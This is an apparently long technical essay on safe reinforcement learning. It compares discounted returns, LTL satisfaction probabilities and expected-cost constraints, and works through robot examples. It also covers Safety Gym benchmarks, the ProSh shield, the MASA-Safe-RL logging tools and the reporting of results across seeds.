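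How close λ must be to 1 depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the patrolling robot, which falls with probability 0.0001 per step, returns to its charger every 10 steps. It will certainly fall eventually, so its probability of visiting the charger infinitely often is 0. But with λ = 0.99, its run ends at the charger with probability 0.91, because it makes about a thousand visits before it falls. With λ = 0.99999, that probability drops to about 0.01. A designer who doesn't know the probability of falling can't tell which of these settings is adequate, and Alur and colleagues say that in practice people just choose a large default value.

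A related construction uses two discount factors, γ₁ at accepting states and γ₂ elsewhere, with a reward of 1 − γ₁ at each accepting state. Its return lies between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999, a robot that always visits the charger every 20 steps has a return of 0.840. A robot that gets stuck at the start 5 percent of the time and otherwise visits every 10 steps has a return of 0.871. Their satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0.95, so the returns differ from these probabilities and rank the robots in the opposite order. Moving both factors closer to 1 in the right proportion would fix this example, but the values needed again depend on the environment. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews constructions of this type and concludes that they match the original LTL objective only in a limit that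 their settings cannot reach.

Some researchers who build rewards from LTL still handle part of the safety problem separately. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) uses an automaton-based reward for the task and adds a "safe padding" that keeps the agent away from risky actions while it learns. The reward alone can't do this because it describes how the finished policy should behave, and the agent may have many accidents before it learns that policy.

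### What an agent can learn from finitely many samples

One could also train directly for the satisfaction probability instead of using rewards. But for endless runs, small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0, while they have only small effects on a discounted return.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, with γ = 0.95. If it never falls, its return is 20. If it falls with probability 0.0001 per step, its expected return is 19.96. Over an endless run, the probability that it never falls is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A learner that watches the robot for a thousand steps will probably not see a fall in either case.

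Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove how much this limits learning by identifying the formulas for which an algorithm can have a PAC guarantee. The guarantee means that, after a certain number of samples, the learned policy's satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible value with probability at least 1 − δ. That number may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, since those are unknown. Algorithms with the analogous guarantee exist for discounted return.

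For LTL, they exist only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Don't fall in the first 20 steps" is finitary, but "never fall" and "eventually reach the goal" are not.

The proof uses two environments that differ only in what two actions do. In the first environment, action a₁ leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, while a₂ leads to a trap with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. Always choosing the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, and always choosing the wrong one never does. Until the agent has seen at least one exit, it can only guess which environment it is in. This gives a lower bound on the number of samples, N:

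N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, the agent needs at least 2,302 samples if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small and the agent doesn't know it, no number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues show that for every non-finitary formula, the same problem occurs in some pair of environments.

They also tested several existing algorithms for learning from LTL formulas in this environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. With more samples, an algorithm was more likely to find a policy within 0.1 of the best, but the number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of success rose steeply as p fell.

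Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for safety specifications. They also showed that no robust translation into discounted reward exists, even for a simple safety specification. A translation is robust if a policy with nearly the best return always has nearly the best satisfaction probability. The result holds even if the translation can modify the environment, as long as each step of the modified environment uses at most one step of the original. Robust translation fails because small changes in the environment can greatly change satisfaction probabilities but not discounted returns.

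These are worst-case results about finding a good policy in an unknown environment. An evaluator can still measure how often a given policy meets a specification with a deadline. The results also don't apply if the designer knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, the p_min that Ashok and colleagues use. Nor do they affect the yard if the specification is "arrive within 20 steps without falling". I think a deadline is the simplest solution for most practical purposes, although somebody has to choose it.

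### Discounted LTL

Another solution is to discount the specification itself. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a version of LTL in which a run gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of being simply true or false. With a discount factor λ below 1, the main operators work as follows:

- F_λ a ("eventually a") scores λⁿ, where n is the first step at which a holds, and 0 if a never holds.
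- G_λ a ("always a") scores 1 − λⁿ, where n is the first step at which a fails, and 1 if a never fails.
- "And" takes the smaller of the two scores.

Events in the distant future hardly affect the score, so PAC learning is possible again. If all the operators have the same discount factor, one can also use finite memory to translate the formula exactly into a discounted reward.

However, discounting changes what the formulas mean, because late failures barely lower the score. With λ = 0.95, a robot that is certain to fall at step 100 scores 0.994 on G_λ ¬fallen, while the short route, which is safe on nine trips in ten, scores only 0.914.

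The full task is F_λ goal ∧ G_λ ¬fallen, again with λ = 0.95. A successful trip of n steps scores 0.95ⁿ on the first part and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.95ⁿ overall. A trip that ends in a fall never reaches the goal and scores 0. The expected scores are therefore the original discounted returns, 0.696 and 0.461, and the robot again takes the route over the ice.

Discounted LTL is still useful when its discounting matches how delay matters, such as when a machine will need replacing anyway and the aim is to postpone its failure. It isn't suitable for claiming that something will probably never happen.

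Its optimal policies can also be complicated. Suppose a robot can stay in a room or leave it for good, and the formula is G_λ room ∧ F_λ ¬room, which requires it both to stay and to leave. If the robot leaves after k steps, the score is the smaller of 1 − λ^k and λ^k. With λ = 0.99, the best k is 69. The robot has to count its steps, although nothing in the room changes while it waits. If a formula uses different discount factors, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory.

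### Why the best policy may need a memory

Memory can become necessary even with ordinary LTL if the reward is discounted and the constraint isn't. Suppose a gate delays the robot by 10 steps on half of its trips, so it reaches a junction at step 2 or step 12. From there, it can cross a patch of ice in 3 steps, with a fall probability of 0.02, or walk around it in 8 steps with no risk of falling. The overall fall probability must not exceed 0.01.

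A memoryless policy treats all arrivals at the junction alike, so the best it can do is cross the ice half the time, which gives a return of 0.542. A policy that remembers the delay can cross the ice when it arrives early and walk around when it arrives late. The fall probability is still 0.01, but the return rises to 0.558 because saving five steps increases the discounted return more after an early arrival.

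If the constraint were discounted at the same rate as the reward, the benefit and the harm of crossing late would shrink by the same factor, and memory would have no advantage here. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) studies problems with a shared discount factor and shows that, under certain conditions, a randomised memoryless policy can be optimal.

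The junction shows another limit of the penalty method. If a fall subtracts λ points and the penalty is discounted along with the reward, then arriving late multiplies the value of both options by the same factor. The robot therefore has the same preference at step 2 and step 12, so no value of λ can make it prefer the ice early and the detour late.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by adding a number to the state, called the safety level. It is the largest probability of reaching an unsafe state that the agent is allowed from that point on. After each step, the average of the possible new levels, weighted by their probabilities, must not exceed the old level. In the example, the robot starts with a level of 0.01 and can assign itself 0.02 for an early arrival and 0 for a late one, because these average to 0.01. A policy that takes both the position and the safety level as input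 needs no other memory.

Sometimes there is no best policy at all. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, describe an agent that must reach a target with probability 1 while keeping its total discounted cost as low as possible. It can wait for free or move to the target at a cost of 1. If it moves with probability δ at each step and the discount factor is β, its expected discounted cost is

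δ / (1 − β(1 − δ))

With β = 0.95, the cost is 0.690 for δ = 0.1 and 0.020 for δ = 0.001. The cost falls as δ shrinks, but at δ = 0 the agent never moves and violates the requirement. So for any policy that meets the requirement, another that waits longer has a lower cost. Savas and colleagues prove that memoryless policies can always get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost. But such a policy may be of little practical use, since an agent with δ = 0.001 takes 1,000 steps on average to reach a target one step away.

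## How does expected cost differ from the probability of a violation?

Many experiments in safe reinforcement learning report the average return and the average cost, but not the probability of satisfying the specification. A cost is a number that the environment assigns to an unsafe step and keeps separate from the reward. The average cost only loosely constrains the probability of a violation. If episodes last 1,000 steps and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, an average cost of 25 is compatible with a violation in every episode or in only one episode out of forty.

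### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions added. With c_t for the cost at step t, the expected cost of a policy is

J_c(π) = E_π[ Σ c_t ]

and the problem is to

maximise J(π) among all policies π with J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget. Some definitions discount the costs, as J(π) discounts the rewards. The robot's problem had the same form, but it limited a probability instead of a mean.

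The expected cost depends on how costs are assigned. If a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the short route has an expected cost of 0.10, the same as its fall probability. Suppose instead that the episode continues to step 20 and each step the robot spends on the ground has a cost of 1. A fall at step 3 then has a total cost of 18, and the expected cost is 1.8, although the fall probability is still 0.10.

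Expected cost is popular partly because it is easy to work with. It has the same form as expected return, so an algorithm can estimate it with a second critic and the same training methods. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so finding the best policy for a small, known MDP is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The survey still treats a limit on expected cumulative cost as the standard constraint.

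### From Safety Gym to current benchmarks

The usual benchmark format goes back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box in a cluttered area whose layout changes every episode. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise.

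The paper measures the mean return, the mean total cost per episode and the average cost per step over all of training. It mentions chance constraints, which limit the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level, but its experiments limit the mean total cost. Ray and colleagues prefer a budget to a second objective because a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer.

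In this literature, "constraint violation" usually means that a policy's mean cost is above the budget, which reveals little about whether a particular episode was unsafe. For example, Ray and colleagues take the amount by which a policy's mean cost exceeds the budget and divide it by the same amount for an agent trained only for reward. Averaged over 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that adjusts a penalty during training, has a violation of 0.026 on this scale and keeps 24 percent of the reward-only agent's return. A violation of 0 would mean only that the mean cost was within the budget, and every episode could still contain unsafe steps.

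In the 2019 paper, the human designer chooses the cost limit d. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set it to 25 per episode in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, and report each algorithm's mean cost as a multiple of that limit. On the PointGoal1 task, the unconstrained agent scores 1.93, or about 48 per episode. TRPO-Lagrangian, a constrained algorithm, scores 0.91, or about 23, and counts as compliant.

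A cost budget of 25 is common but not universal. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) uses 25 for its Safety-Gymnasium tasks but 5 for a simpler task. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses budgets of 10 and 5 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and runs the competing algorithms in OmniSafe, a 2023 software library, with the library's recommended settings. A shared budget makes algorithms easier to compare, but nothing about the simulated rooms makes 25 the boundary between a safe and an unsafe mean cost.

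Some recent work, such as *CORE-RL* and *SC2*, does measure or limit probabilities.

### Two policies with the same mean cost

Two hypothetical policies run in a task with 1,000 steps per episode and a budget of 25. The steady policy has exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode. The erratic policy is unsafe at all 1,000 steps in 2.5 percent of episodes and safe throughout the rest. Both have a mean cost of 25, so both just meet the budget.

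| Measure | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Probability of a cost-free episode | 0 | 0.975 |
| Probability that an episode costs at most 25 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Mean cost of the worst 5 percent of episodes | 25 | 500 |

The erratic policy is far more likely to satisfy the specification "no unsafe step", but the steady policy is more likely to satisfy "at most 25 unsafe steps". When safety is measured by the probability of satisfaction instead of mean cost, which policy is safer therefore depends on the chosen specification.

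The last row is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as a way to limit rare but severe outcomes, but note that CVaR constraints often don't fit the linear structure that makes expected cost convenient.

The erratic policy's mean cost is also hard to estimate. A test of ten episodes has a 78 percent chance of showing no cost at all, and otherwise the average cost in the test is at least 100, four times the budget. The standard deviation of the policy's cost per episode is about 156, so it takes about 3,900 episodes to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the mean. For the steady policy, one episode is enough to measure the mean cost exactly.

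### When cost and probability agree

The two measures are equal if the environment charges 1 at the first violation, nothing afterwards, and doesn't discount. An episode's total cost is then 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't, so

J_c(π) = 1 × Pr(violation) + 0 × Pr(no violation) = Pr(violation)

This rule requires the environment to end the episode at the first violation or record that one has occurred. With a monitor, the same method works for any safety specification, since the environment can assign a cost of 1 when the monitor first enters its Failed state. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that cost formulations do not directly capture temporal requirements, which is a fair criticism of cost functions without a monitor.

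If the environment charges for every unsafe step, the mean cost is a product of two quantities:

J_c(π) = Pr(violation) × (mean cost of the episodes with a violation)

Both policies have an expected cost of 25, which is 1 × 25 for the steady policy and 0.025 × 1,000 for the erratic policy. The mean alone doesn't show which two factors produced it.

### What discounting does to a cost

Discounting makes expected cost differ from the probability of a violation even if the environment assigns a cost only once per episode. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 has a discounted cost of 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. A policy that always violates the specification at step 300 therefore stays within a budget of 0.05, which looks like a 5 percent limit on violations. So does any policy whose violations all happen at step 299 or later.

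Kushwaha and colleagues write that if entering a failure state costs 1, the expected cost is "essentially" the discounted probability of failure, and they then treat it as the failure probability itself. Ignoring the discount is a good approximation if failures come early or γ is very close to 1. At γ = 0.999, a violation at step 300 would cost 0.74. The agent must also incur the cost only once per failure. If it stays in the failure state and incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever, the discounted cost of that failure at γ = 0.99 is 100 times as large.

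For a single charge at the first violation, the discounted cost does give an upper limit on the probability if no episode is longer than T steps. Each violation then costs at least γ^T, so

Pr(violation) ≤ J_c(π) / γ^T

In the yard, with γ = 0.95 and T = 20, a discounted budget of about 0.0036 ensures a fall probability of at most 0.01. The long route meets this budget, with a discounted cost of 0.0033. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the corresponding budget would be about 0.0000004, far too small to be practical.

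Discounting also changes what a budget of 25 means. Ray and colleagues sum costs without discounting, so their mean cost is the average number of unsafe steps in an episode. Ji and colleagues define the constraint with discounted costs, but their results give the cost per episode. With a budget of 25 on the discounted sum at γ = 0.99, a policy could be unsafe at a quarter of all steps, or about 250 in 1,000.

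### What a mean cost can prove

Markov's inequality gives the best general limit on a probability when one knows only the mean. If C is an episode's total undiscounted cost, which is never negative, then for any level a above 0,

Pr(C ≥ a) ≤ J_c(π) / a

If a fraction p of episodes each have a cost of at least a, those episodes alone contribute at least p × a to the mean cost.

With a mean cost of 25, at most half of all episodes can have a cost of 50 or more, and at most 2.5 percent can have a cost of 1,000 or more. The erratic policy reaches this last limit exactly. But if each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the probability of any violation is the probability that C ≥ 1, and the inequality only limits this to 25, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1. The same is true whenever a is no larger than the mean cost.

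The mean also gives a lower limit on the violation probability. An episode of 1,000 steps can't cost more than 1,000, so if the mean is 25, at least 2.5 percent of episodes must contain a violation. The two limits place the violation probability between 0.025 and 1, and the two policies in the table are at opposite ends of that range. The range is just as wide for the compliant result on PointGoal1. If its episodes have 1,000 steps that cost at most 1 each, anywhere from 0 to 97.7 percent of the episodes could be cost-free.

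Markov's inequality becomes useful when the mean cost is well below 1. In Safety-Gymnasium, several algorithms have a mean cost of 0.00 times the limit of 25 on the AntPush1 task. Allowing for rounding, this is less than 0.125 per episode, so if every unsafe step has a cost of at least 1, fewer than 12.5 percent of the test episodes contained one. Using the inequality to guarantee violations in at most 1 percent of episodes requires a limit of 0.01 per episode, 2,500 times stricter than 25.

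### ProSh

A limit on expected cost leaves open how to enforce it while the agent is still learning. ProSh, the 2025 method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, uses a shield, a mechanism that corrects the agent's choices before it acts. The shield needs no model of the environment, but it relies on a learned critic that estimates the lowest expected discounted cost achievable after each action. It works roughly as follows:

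1. The agent keeps track of its remaining budget, which starts at the total budget or slightly below.
2. The main policy proposes a probability for each action and a budget for what happens after it.
3. If a proposed budget is lower than the critic's estimate for that action, the shield raises it to the estimate.
4. If the discounted average of these budgets fits within the remaining budget, the shield changes nothing. Otherwise, it shifts just enough probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost. If even that action doesn't fit, the agent takes it anyway.
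5. The agent draws an action at random from the corrected probabilities and updates its budget according to the state it reaches.

Suppose the remaining budget is 0.5, a risky action costs 1, the safest action costs nothing, and there is no discount. If the main policy always proposes the risky action, the shield allows it half the time, so the expected cost is 0.5, equal to the budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar example to argue for their method, because a traditional shield would always block the risky action and miss the best policy within the budget. But in the example above, half of all episodes contain the risky action. The shield keeps the mean cost within the budget, so an owner who needs a low probability of violation would have to set the costs and the budget accordingly.

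The safety guarantee also depends on the critic. If Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, γ_c is the discount factor for costs, and the starting budget is large enough for the critic's estimates, then

expected discounted cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c)

The last term is the safety slack, for which the paper gives slightly different constants in different places. At γ_c = 0.99, the slack is 200Δ, so a critic that is wrong by 0.05 somewhere could allow an extra cost of 10, as much as the largest budget in the experiments. The slack shrinks to zero if the critic becomes accurate, which happens in small environments with enough exploration. But early in training the critic has been trained on little data, and in a continuous environment nobody can check its error at every state. The paper suggests a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy as future work.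 Its proof that the shielded policies include a nearly optimal one covers only deterministic environments.

The experiments compare ProSh with five other algorithms on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three seeds each. On the two tasks with a speed limit, ProSh stays within the cost budget of 10 throughout training. On the two tasks where the robot has to circle without leaving a marked area, it stays within that budget after a short initial period. The two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal are harder and have a budget of 5. ProSh's mean cost is below 5 on both, but on one of them the spread between seeds extends above 5. The paper calls ProSh unsafe on the other, though much safer than most of its competitors.

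PPO-Saute, an older method that also tracks the remaining budget, was the most consistently safe competitor. It earned almost no reward on the two hazard tasks but had the highest reward of any method on one of the speed-limit tasks. ProSh therefore looks like a good compromise on these tasks, though three seeds are few. These results are for mean cost, which could be just under 5 even if every episode had a violation.

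### Costly steps in a row

Eckel and colleagues propose a metric for whether unsafe steps come one after another, which neither the mean cost nor a "no unsafe step" verdict shows. Their expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) is the length of the longest run of costly steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. In one illustration, two episodes have similar total costs, but the longest run is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other. In an experiment on the Circle2D-3 task, they found EMCC values of 0.20 and 0.50 at equal cost rates.

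When harm builds up, it matters whether violations are separate or consecutive. A motor that overheats for 25 separate seconds may cool down each time, while 25 seconds in a row could destroy it. If each second of overheating adds 1 to the cost, both episodes have a total cost of 25, and both violate "never overheat", but the longest run of overheating is 1 second in the first and 25 seconds in the second.

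EMCC can't replace the mean cost, because a policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe, as Eckel and colleagues found. A robot that is unsafe at every other step has a longest run of 1 but a cost of 500 per episode. EMCC also has the same weakness as the mean cost, because it is an average. The erratic policy has an EMCC of 0.025 × 1,000 = 25, the same as a steady policy whose 25 unsafe steps always come in a row. If the owner knows that the motor can stand three seconds of overheating but not four, the specification "never four overheated seconds in a row" is more direct than EMCC. It is a safety specification, so an evaluator can estimate its satisfaction probability in the usual way.

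### The case for measuring cost

Like a robustness score, a cost can show how much a run violates a specification, while a verdict of 1 or 0 shows only whether it does. Suppose two delivery robots touch furniture on every trip, one for 2 steps and the other for 400, and each step of contact has a cost of 1. Both have a satisfaction probability of 0 for "never touch the furniture", but their mean costs are 2 and 400. If an algorithm reduced the mean cost from 400 to 2 during training, a plot of mean cost would show the improvement, but the satisfaction rate would stay at 0.

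Costs can also reflect severity if the designer assigns, for example, a cost of 1 to a broken vase and 10,000 to an injured person. Safety Gym's standard setup instead assigns a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, whatever the cause, so its mean cost measures how often and for how long the robot is unsafe, but not how bad the consequences are.

For some kinds of harm, the mean cost is the right measure. If the cost is energy use or wear on a machine, a company that runs 10,000 episodes will accumulate a total cost of about 250,000 with either the steady or the erratic policy, and has little reason to care how that cost is spread across episodes. The spread matters a great deal if a single bad episode could injure someone. An evaluator who has logged the cost of every step can calculate the mean cost, the share of episodes with any violation and the mean cost of those episodes from the same data,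 with almost no extra work.

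## How are the two metrics reported during training?

Researchers usually report a training run as two learning curves plotted against the number of environment steps. One shows the average return, and the other shows the satisfaction or violation rate.

Suppose the robot trains on 10,000 trips, with a penalty of 10 points for a fall. It stands still for the first 1,000 trips, then discovers the ice, and after 3,000 trips has learned to prefer the long route. Even then it crosses the ice on one trip in ten, picked at random, because it is still exploring. These are the expected values in each phase, with the penalty left out of the return:

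| Trips | Behaviour | Expected discounted return | Probability of never falling | Expected falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | Stands still | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 to 3,000 | Short route | 0.696 | 0.90 | 200 |
| 3,001 to 10,000 | Long route on nine trips in ten | 0.485 | 0.9855 | about 100 |

Either curve alone would be misleading, because the satisfaction rate is highest at the start of training, when the robot isn't moving, and the return is highest when the robot falls most often.

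A plot should leave the penalty out of the return, as the table does. With the penalty, the return over the ice would be about −0.16 instead of 0.696, and a reader couldn't tell whether a low value meant many falls or few arrivals.

The choice of horizontal axis also matters, because plotting against steps instead of trips makes the most dangerous phase look shorter. A trip over the ice lasts at most 5 steps, while a robot that stands still uses all 20. The 2,000 trips over the ice are 20 percent of the trips but only about 8 percent of the steps.

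### Training episodes, checkpoints and totals

At the end of this run, one could describe the robot's safety with any of three numbers:

- **The violation rate in recent training episodes** is about 0.0145. It measures how dangerous the robot is while it is still learning and exploring.
- **The violation rate of a frozen checkpoint** is about 0.005. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy, here one that always takes the long route. Its violation rate in fresh episodes estimates how dangerous the robot would be if the owner stopped training and used that copy.
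- **The cumulative number of violations** is about 300. It measures how much harm the whole training run caused.

If the owner requires a satisfaction probability of 0.99, the checkpoint meets the requirement, but it would appear to fail if judged by the training episodes. Training episodes can also make a checkpoint look safer than it is. This can happen when greedy evaluation turns a policy that often crosses the ice into one that always does, or when a shield corrects the agent's actions during training and the owner then removes it. A published checkpoint result should therefore state whether the shield was on.

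The cumulative number of violations never decreases, and the slope of its curve is the current violation rate. Two runs could end with the same policy, one after 30 falls and the other after 3,000. For a robot that learns in a real yard, this difference may matter more than anything else in the plot. If training happens entirely in a simulator, the falls do no damage and the final checkpoint matters most.

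Dividing the total number of falls by the number of trips gives a fall rate of 0.03. This is an average over the robot's policies during training, none of which had that rate. The average cost per step over all of training, which Ray and colleagues report for Safety Gym, is also an average over many policies.

Comparisons of cumulative violations need a common unit of exposure. If two robots each fall on 0.5 percent of trips, but one takes 5 steps per trip and the other 15, then after 150,000 steps each, the faster robot has fallen about 150 times and the slower one about 50 times. After 10,000 trips each, both have fallen about 50 times.

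Measuring checkpoints takes extra episodes. Testing 20 checkpoints on 299 long trips each would take about 90,000 steps, compared with about 127,000 for the training itself, so it often makes more sense to test a few checkpoints thoroughly than many superficially. An example script in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* loads each saved checkpoint and evaluates it for one episode. That is enough to check that the software works, but the satisfaction rate from one episode can only be 0 or 1.

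Training curves are cheaper because the episodes already exist, but they are a poor substitute, as the comparison by Gros and colleagues showed.

### How a moving average mixes policies

Each episode's verdict on the specification is either 0 or 1, so programs usually plot a moving average, often over the last 100 episodes. This average includes episodes from older policies.

When the robot changes from standing still to crossing the ice, its satisfaction probability drops immediately from 1 to 0.90. Twenty trips later, the last 100 trips include 80 without risk and 20 over the ice, so the moving average is about 0.98. The average takes another 80 trips to reach about 0.90. If training stopped after those first 20 trips, the last point on the curve would make the final policy look much safer than it is.

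A shorter window reacts faster but is noisier. At a satisfaction probability of 0.90, the average over 100 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.03. Averaging over 1,000 episodes reduces the standard deviation to about 0.01, but the delay is ten times as long.

An exponential moving average covers all past episodes instead of a fixed window. It gives each new episode a small weight, such as 0.01, and shrinks the weights of all earlier ones. After 100 trips over the ice, the trips before those 100 still have 37 percent of the weight, so the average is about 0.937. Their weight falls below 5 percent after about 300 trips.

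The widely used training library documented in Ray's *MetricsLogger API* offers both kinds of average and a lifetime sum, which suits cumulative violations. The window applies to each parallel component separately, so with a window of 100 and eight components collecting episodes, a point on the curve could average up to 800 episodes.

### Logging in MASA-Safe-RL

The MASA library, in full MASA-Safe-RL, records rewards and safety verdicts together. Goodall, Adalat and colleagues (2025), in *MASA-Safe-RL*, describe it as being at a very early stage, so details may change. MASA-Safe-RL's *Core Wrappers* documents a reward monitor and a constraint monitor, which add measurements to the information that the environment returns after each step. With the constraint type described in MASA-Safe-RL's *Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) Constraint*, they record:

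| When | Reward monitor | Constraint monitor |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | The reward | The cost, and a violation flag that is 1 if the cost is at least 0.5 |
| At the end of an episode | Total reward and length | The number of unsafe steps, and "satisfied", which is 1 if there were none and 0 otherwise |

The total reward is undiscounted, so a user who wants J(π) has to compute the discounted sums from the step rewards. In the yard, the total would be 1 on every successful trip, whichever route the robot took.

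"cum_unsafe" counts the unsafe steps in a single episode, because the monitor resets it for every episode, but its name could be mistaken for the cumulative violations of a training run. The number of violating episodes in the whole run can be found by counting the training episodes whose "satisfied" value is 0.

"Satisfied" also has different meanings under different constraints. MASA-Safe-RL's *Step-wise Probabilistic Constraint* limits the fraction of unsafe steps in an episode. If the limit is 0.1, a 40-step episode with three unsafe steps has a fraction of 0.075 and counts as satisfied, but the PCTL monitor would set the flag to 0. Averaging the flag over episodes therefore gives different satisfaction rates for the same behaviour. The PCTL monitor's flag covers only a single episode, so checking a PCTL formula would require comparing a frozen policy's average flag with the required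 probability.

The library's logger computes a moving average of these episode values. According to MASA-Safe-RL's *Logging*, it keeps the last 100 values by default but excludes the newest one, which it treats as the current episode. The average therefore covers 99 episodes, and is 1 with no violations and about 0.990 with one, so it can never equal the long route's 0.995.

*Tabular Safe RL Baselines*, a MASA-Safe-RL tutorial, prints results for training and evaluation episodes in separate blocks. For one algorithm, it can also report how often a backup policy overrode the agent's choice, which helps distinguish an agent that has learned to be safe from one that the backup policy constantly has to correct. The tutorial trains for only 20 steps and evaluates on one episode, which it notes is too little for performance claims. For real comparisons, it recommends several seeds and confidence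 intervals.

### Averages over seeds

A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a training run, such as the network's initial weights and the exploratory actions. Runs with different seeds can produce very different policies, so researchers repeat training with several seeds and usually plot the mean, often with a shaded band of one standard deviation.

Suppose five seeds produce policies with satisfaction rates of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.75. The mean of 0.95 meets a requirement of 0.95, but the fifth policy does not, because it violates the specification in a quarter of its episodes. The mean estimates the probability that a newly trained policy satisfies the specification in one episode. This is useful for comparing training algorithms, but an owner who installs one policy needs to know that policy's satisfaction rate.

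The shaded band doesn't help much. The standard deviation of the five values is 0.11, so the band runs from 0.84 to 1.06. Its upper end is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1, and its lower end is well above the worst policy's value.

Averaging across seeds can also produce a pair of return and satisfaction values that no single policy has. If four seeds learn the long route and one learns the short route, the mean return is 0.508 and the mean probability of never falling is 0.976. A reader could mistake these averages for the results of a compromise between the routes, which none of the five robots learned. Plotting each seed as a point, with return on one axis and satisfaction on the other, would show the two groups.

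### Variation between seeds and between episodes

Two kinds of randomness affect the mean over seeds. Different seeds produce policies with different satisfaction probabilities, and each policy's measured rate depends on which episodes happened to occur. With k seeds and m test episodes for each, the variance of the mean is

(σ² + w/m) / k

where σ² is the variance of the true satisfaction probabilities between seeds, and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single verdict.

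If each policy in the five-seed example ran for 100 episodes, sampling error would account for only about 3 percent of the variance between the measured rates. The rest would come from real differences between the policies, so running 10,000 episodes per policy would reduce the standard error of the mean only from 0.050 to 0.049. Training ten seeds instead of five would reduce it to 0.035, if the policies varied as much.

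Each policy needs its own confidence interval, because pooling the 500 episodes would treat them as if they all came from one policy. The pooled Clopper–Pearson interval, for 475 successes in 500 episodes, is about 0.93 to 0.97. The separate intervals are 0.964 to 1 for each policy with 100 successes and 0.65 to 0.83 for the policy with 75. The last policy clearly fails the requirement, and chance in which episodes were sampled doesn't explain the failure.

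A useful table would list the return, the satisfaction rate, the number of episodes and an interval for each seed, and mark the worst seed. If there are too many seeds for a table, a plot can show each one as a thin line.

The worst seed's measured satisfaction rate can be low partly by chance. If 20 policies all have a true satisfaction probability of 0.99 and each runs for 100 episodes, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one will have a measured rate of 0.97 or lower. Retesting the worst policy on new episodes would show whether it is actually worse. The lowest rate also tends to drop as the number of seeds grows, so algorithms should be compared using the same number of seeds.

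A few seeds can easily miss a rare training failure. If one training run in ten produces an unsafe policy, the probability that five runs all produce safe policies is 0.59. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one unsafe policy requires 29 runs. Extra test episodes on the first five policies can't replace the additional runs.

### A shield computed from known probabilities

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues plot safety and reward during training for an agent with a shield. Before training, a program uses the known transition probabilities to compute an upper bound for each state on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. During training, the shield restricts the agent's choices based on these bounds and the agent's current safety level.

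Besides two versions of Bridge Crossing, the tasks are:

- **Media streaming.** The agent manages a buffer that holds up to 20 data packets. At each step a packet leaves with probability 0.7. The agent can fill the buffer fast, adding a packet with probability 0.9, or slowly, with probability 0.1. It gets a reward of −1 whenever the buffer is empty, and an episode is unsafe if the agent uses the fast option more than 20 times in 40 steps.
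- **Colour bomb.** The agent moves on a grid towards coloured zones, which are worth a reward of 1, and must avoid bombs. One move in ten goes in an unintended direction. The first version has a 9-by-9 grid, and the second has a 15-by-15 grid on which the rewarding zones change at random.
- **Pacman.** The agent collects coins on a 15-by-19 map and must avoid a ghost. The model of the ghost and the agent has more than 100,000 states, even without the coins.

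The paper compares the shielded agent with unshielded PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to improve the return at each update while keeping the expected cost within a limit.

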